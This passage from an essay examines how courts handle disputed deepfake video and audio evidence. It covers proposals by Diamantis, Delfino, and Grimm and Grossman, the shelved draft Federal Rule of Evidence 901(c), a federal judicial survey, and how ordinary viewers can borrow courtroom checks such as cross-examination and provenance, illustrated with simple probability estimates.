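Diamantis and colleagues accept that no expert or program will be able to recognise the best fakes, but they still expect courts to cope. They argue that proposals relying on detection assume every fake contains a hidden flaw. They also do not expect legislation to keep fakes out of court. In the United States, the First Amendment limits what lawmakers can ban, because the same tools have honest uses, such as giving people with throat cancer a version of their own voice.

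Their confidence comes from how courts treat witnesses. Courts have no dependable test for lying, and a skilled liar sounds the same as an honest witness. They let both testify anyway, then let the other side ask questions, produce contrary evidence and point out who benefits. Paintings and early photographs were also easy to falsify, and courts learned to examine where they came from. Diamantis and colleagues think a perfect fake puts video in the same position as testimony, and that jurors will learn to judge a video by the circumstances around it.

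The history of testimony supports them. English and American courts once barred people with a stake in a case from testifying, for fear that they would lie. They largely abandoned this rule in the nineteenth century, and trials continued to work because jurors could hear about a witness's stake and allow for it.

A rough calculation shows how questioning the person who supplied a clip can raise its credence without any analysis of the picture. Suppose a party offers a clip of the mayor's punch with a false-footage rate of 0.001, which gives a credence of 33 percent. The person who supplied it has to testify. If nine in ten honest people and half of forgers get through cross-examination with their story intact, getting through multiplies the odds by 1.8. The other side also demands the phone with the original file. If nine in ten honest people and three in ten forgers can produce it, producing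 it multiplies the odds by 3. If the two tests are independent, passing both raises the credence to 73 percent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because a forger who prepares well for one test will probably prepare for the other.

The comparison with testimony works less well when nobody claims to have witnessed the recorded events. A lawyer can't cross-examine a security camera, and a technician who explains how it works may know nothing about what it recorded. Cross-examination is also expensive because both sides need lawyers and sometimes a forensic expert. People who bring housing and family disputes often have neither.

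Much of the harm can also happen before anyone questions the evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which prosecutors used to obtain an indictment. A grand jury hears only the prosecution, so no opponent could test the evidence. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the public docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, but the case is a warning about any convincing forgery.

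Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors to become shrewder, but the experiments on filmed confessions give reason to doubt this. Many viewers who accepted that a confession was a deepfake still concluded from it that the person had done what it showed her confessing to. A vivid scene may be harder to set aside than testimony, in which case what jurors have learned about lying witnesses won't fully apply to video.

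### Who should decide whether a recording is genuine

The law professor Rebecca Delfino wants judges to screen disputed recordings more strictly. Her 2023 article identifies three difficulties: proving whether a recording is genuine, answering false claims that it is a deepfake, and preventing jurors from doubting everything. She proposes that the judge, rather than the jury, decide whether a recording is authentic and then instruct the jury on how to use it. She would also limit how far lawyers can exploit general suspicion. Delfino (2025) revised the proposal for the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, arguing that witness testimony and metadata (information stored in a file about how it was made) may not be enough to expose AI manipulation.

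Delfino's argument holds even if judges are no better than jurors at spotting fakes. A judge can hold a hearing before the trial, call for the original file, and consider material that the jury may not hear, because most rules of evidence don't bind judges on such preliminary questions. If the recording turns out to be fake, jurors never see it and don't have to forget it. Her remedy would also help honest parties, because a ruling before trial would stop the other side from telling jurors that real footage is fake. Axios quotes Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, on police body-camera footage, which a defence lawyer could call fake with some success in places where people distrust the police.

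However, an error by the judge becomes harder to correct. If she wrongly finds a fake authentic and tells the jury so, the defendant loses the chance to persuade the jurors that it is fake. If she wrongly excludes a genuine video, the jury will not consider it.

Other proposals leave more to the jury. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) describes one by Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and the computer scientist Maura Grossman. The party challenging a recording would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated it. The recording would then be admissible only if its value as proof outweighed the unfair harm it might do to the challenger.

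### The draft rule and its delay

The committee's own draft, Rule 901(c), reproduced in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), has a similar first step. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence to support that finding. The side offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word will not ordinarily be enough at that point, since someone who was present may also mistake a good fake for the real thing. Unlike Delfino's proposal, the draft would still let the opposing party attack the recording in front of the jury.

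The first step, which requires challengers to produce evidence of fabrication, protects genuine recordings. Suppose a court receives 1,000 recordings, 10 of them fabricated. If a bare objection forced the other side to prove authenticity, and one honest party in twenty failed because the original file was gone or an expert cost too much, the court would lose about 50 genuine recordings to keep out at most 10 fakes. If challengers had to produce evidence first, and could do so against only 30 of the genuine recordings and 8 of the fakes, the court would lose one or two genuine recordings at the same failure rate and could still keep out 8 fakes.

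The same step is hard on a person incriminated by a perfect fake. Delfino opens her article with a reader who sees himself rob a shop in a sharp surveillance video and knows that he wasn't there. He can find no flaw in the file, so he needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a receipt from another town. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed eight facts that could support a challenge, and Brinsa reproduces the list. It includes missing metadata, the absence of the original file, gaps in the record of who held it, the other side's known use of AI tools, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording.

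The second step could exclude strong evidence of surprising events. At a false-footage rate of 0.001, the clip of the mayor's punch multiplies the odds of a punch by 500 but raises the credence only to 33 percent. If every false clip of that kind were AI-generated, a judge with no other evidence would have to find the clip probably fake and keep it from the jury. A party who also brought a second witness or the heckler's medical records would meet the standard. In practice, the rule would require corroboration for footage of an improbable event, at least once someone had raised a serious doubt.

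The draft also addresses the liar's dividend. According to a committee note, judges can already exclude a general demonstration that fakes are easy to make, as one did in a 2019 case about text messages. They can also restrain lawyers who make arguments without evidence. In Lee v. City of Troy, a judge overturned a verdict for the defendant because its lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

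None of this is in force, and as of early December 2026 Rule 901 still applies in its old form. In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment wasn't yet warranted, but kept the draft ready in case that changed. It also held back a separate proposal, Rule 707, on evidence that openly comes from AI, such as the output of a program that compares two works of art. At its October meeting the committee heard from a panel that included Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI. According to Brinsa, she doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future, and said that watermarks would improve but never become completely reliable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

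The committee is waiting mainly because few deepfake disputes have reached federal judges. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, surveyed federal judges, and 931 (45 percent) replied. Fifteen reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of the fifteen had seen this only once. Only five of the fifteen thought the committee should consider changing the rules. Objections without supporting evidence fail in most federal courtrooms, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

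Pfefferkorn thinks the existing rules are adequate. She knows of no lawyer who has knowingly submitted a deepfake, and suggests that the risk of losing their licence deters them. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, the National Center for State Courts also says it knows of no confirmed case. Delfino told Law360, in *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, that the delay will leave judges without the tools they need for at least three to five years.

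The survey is weaker evidence for waiting than it appears. Like an archive of fact-checks, it misses fakes good enough to raise no suspicion. It also covered only federal judges, while most family, housing and small-claims disputes go to state courts. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. The committee learned of the Texas fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

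### Court methods without a court

A court can put the person who supplied a clip under oath, demand the original file and punish a lie, powers that someone watching the clip on a phone doesn't have. These powers also affect which clips reach court. Someone who submits a fake exhibit has to give a name and risks losing the case, as the Mendones plaintiffs did, while someone posting anonymously risks almost nothing. If that deterred nine forgers in ten, the false-footage rate for the mayor's punch might fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the credence would rise from 33 to 83 percent. The advantage may be smaller, because the parties to a lawsuit have more reason than most people to cheat.

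A viewer can still ask the two questions behind Rule 901. First, does anyone who was there vouch for the footage, by name and in enough detail for others to check? Second, which camera recorded it, and how did the file get from there to the screen? The post with the Myanmar fault video gave the site's coordinates, which helped answer the second question. For most reposted clips, a viewer can't answer either question and has little to judge the clip by except what she knows about the account that posted it.

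A viewer can check several items on Capra's list by searching for an earlier or longer copy, comparing the clip with weather reports or other footage, and seeing whether the account usually posts generated video. Missing metadata might matter for a file taken straight from a phone, but it isn't evidence against a clip from social media, since platforms routinely remove it.

A viewer, like a court under the draft rule, should also not go looking for proof that a video is authentic just because a comment calls it obviously AI without giving a reason. If the comment points to a watermark or to the original clip, she can check that.

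Courts also have to reach a decision, while viewers can wait. A judge has to admit or exclude the recording, and a jury has to reach a verdict on the evidence the two sides have presented. A viewer can hold a credence of 33 percent, avoid sharing the clip, and see whether a second recording turns up.
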